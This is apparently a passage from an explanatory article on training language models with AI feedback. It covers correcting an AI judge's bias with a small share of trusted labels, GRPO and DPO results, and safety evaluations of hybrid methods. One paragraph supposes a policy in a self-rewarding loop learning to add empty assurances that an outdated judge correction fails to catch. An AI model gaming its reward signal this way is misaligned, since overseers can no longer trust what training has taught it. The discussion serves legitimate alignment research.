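The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. For summaries, it still added 2.4 points when only 5% of the labels were trusted. However, the trusted labels came from other models. Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for people on summaries and dialogue, and it also graded those two tasks. When a GPT model graded them instead, the gains were smaller, at 2.2 points for summaries and 1.6 for dialogue, and the dialogue gain was within the margin of error.

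The estimate of the bias is itself uncertain when there are few trusted labels, and adding more AI labels doesn't fix this. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore sometimes remove only part of the estimated bias. If B is the size of the judge's bias, n the number of trusted examples and S the variation in the trusted labels that the judge's labels can't explain, the best share to remove is approximately

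$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

In the length example, if the judge chooses the longer response whenever people do, S is about 0.14. With 500 human labels, the formula removes 99% of the estimated bias. With 20, it removes 85%, because the estimate is less reliable. During training, the method applies the same formula to gradients instead of percentages and keeps adjusting the share it removes.

Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with 5% trusted labels and a smaller model as judge. It reached 76% accuracy, compared with 71% from simply mixing the labels and 66% from the trusted labels alone. But a judge with random weights also raised accuracy from 66% to 71%. Such a judge contains no information about which response is better, so some of the benefit must have another cause, perhaps a stabilising effect on training.

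The researchers also combined checkable answers with a noisy reward model in GRPO training on school mathematics. With true answers for 5% of the prompts, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reached 72.1% accuracy, and with 30% it reached 75.2%. The closest competing method was 1.5 to 2 points behind. Their DPO experiment is less informative about people because its "human" labels came from UltraFeedback, where language models scored the responses. They simulated the judge by reversing 10% of those labels at random, so the experiment tests the effect of random errors but not of a judge's consistent preferences.

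Neither study tested a self-rewarding loop, where the judge's bias can change every round. The updated judge could relabel the same human-marked pairs with little effort, but those pairs would contain old responses. If the policy has since developed a new tendency, such as adding empty assurances, the old pairs may contain no examples of it, and the correction would not account for it. A developer would then need some fresh human labels from later rounds.

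### What developers combine

Liu and colleagues report that many systems trained with AI feedback keep some human supervision, because a judge's bias or overconfidence can distort what the policy learns. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic uses for its Claude models, originally relied on human labels for helpfulness, and Tencent's hybrid method used known answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the judge with an automatic check. DeepSeek used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1, and the reward in such training often comes from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

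None of these is a closed loop. They also date from 2022 to 2025, so they don't show how much the strongest models of 2026 learn from their own judgements. A developer could use self-judgement for open-ended requests and rely on people or programs for other tasks.

### Tests of safety behaviour

Automatic checks rarely help with safety, since no program can reliably decide whether a reply to a delicate question is harmful or needlessly evasive. The main evidence that AI feedback improves safety is still the human ratings collected by Bai et al. and Lee et al., who trained their policies with a separate judge.

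The *HRLAIF* experiments also tested targeted training. GPT-4 read the policy's responses to 14,000 harmful prompts and helped find about 1,000 prompts that had produced harmful answers. The policy then rewrote those answers to be harmless, and each rewrite was paired as the chosen response with the original as the rejected one. This avoids the problem of a shared fault, because an outside model finds the harm and only one response in the pair should contain it. GPT-4 judged harmfulness correctly roughly 88% of the time.

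On 6,500 prompts designed to provoke toxic statements about minority groups, a classifier marked 1.84% of the starting model's responses as toxic. The lowest rate during training was 0.61% with plain AI labels and 0.31% with the hybrid method. The hybrid method also reached only 0.61% without the rewritten pairs, so the rewrites probably account for the difference of about 20 responses. Human raters judged 20 answers to safety prompts from each model and found 18 satisfactory from the starting model, 19 after plain training and all 20 after hybrid training. Twenty answers per model are too few to separate the methods.

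There is much less evidence about safety for models that supply their own training signal. Yuan and colleagues did not evaluate it. In *EVOLM*, Li and colleagues found that the judge, using the model's rubrics, picked the safe response 25.0% of the time before training and 43.5% after. They did not measure how the trained policy responds to harmful requests, and a model that is better at recognising a harmful answer may still write one.
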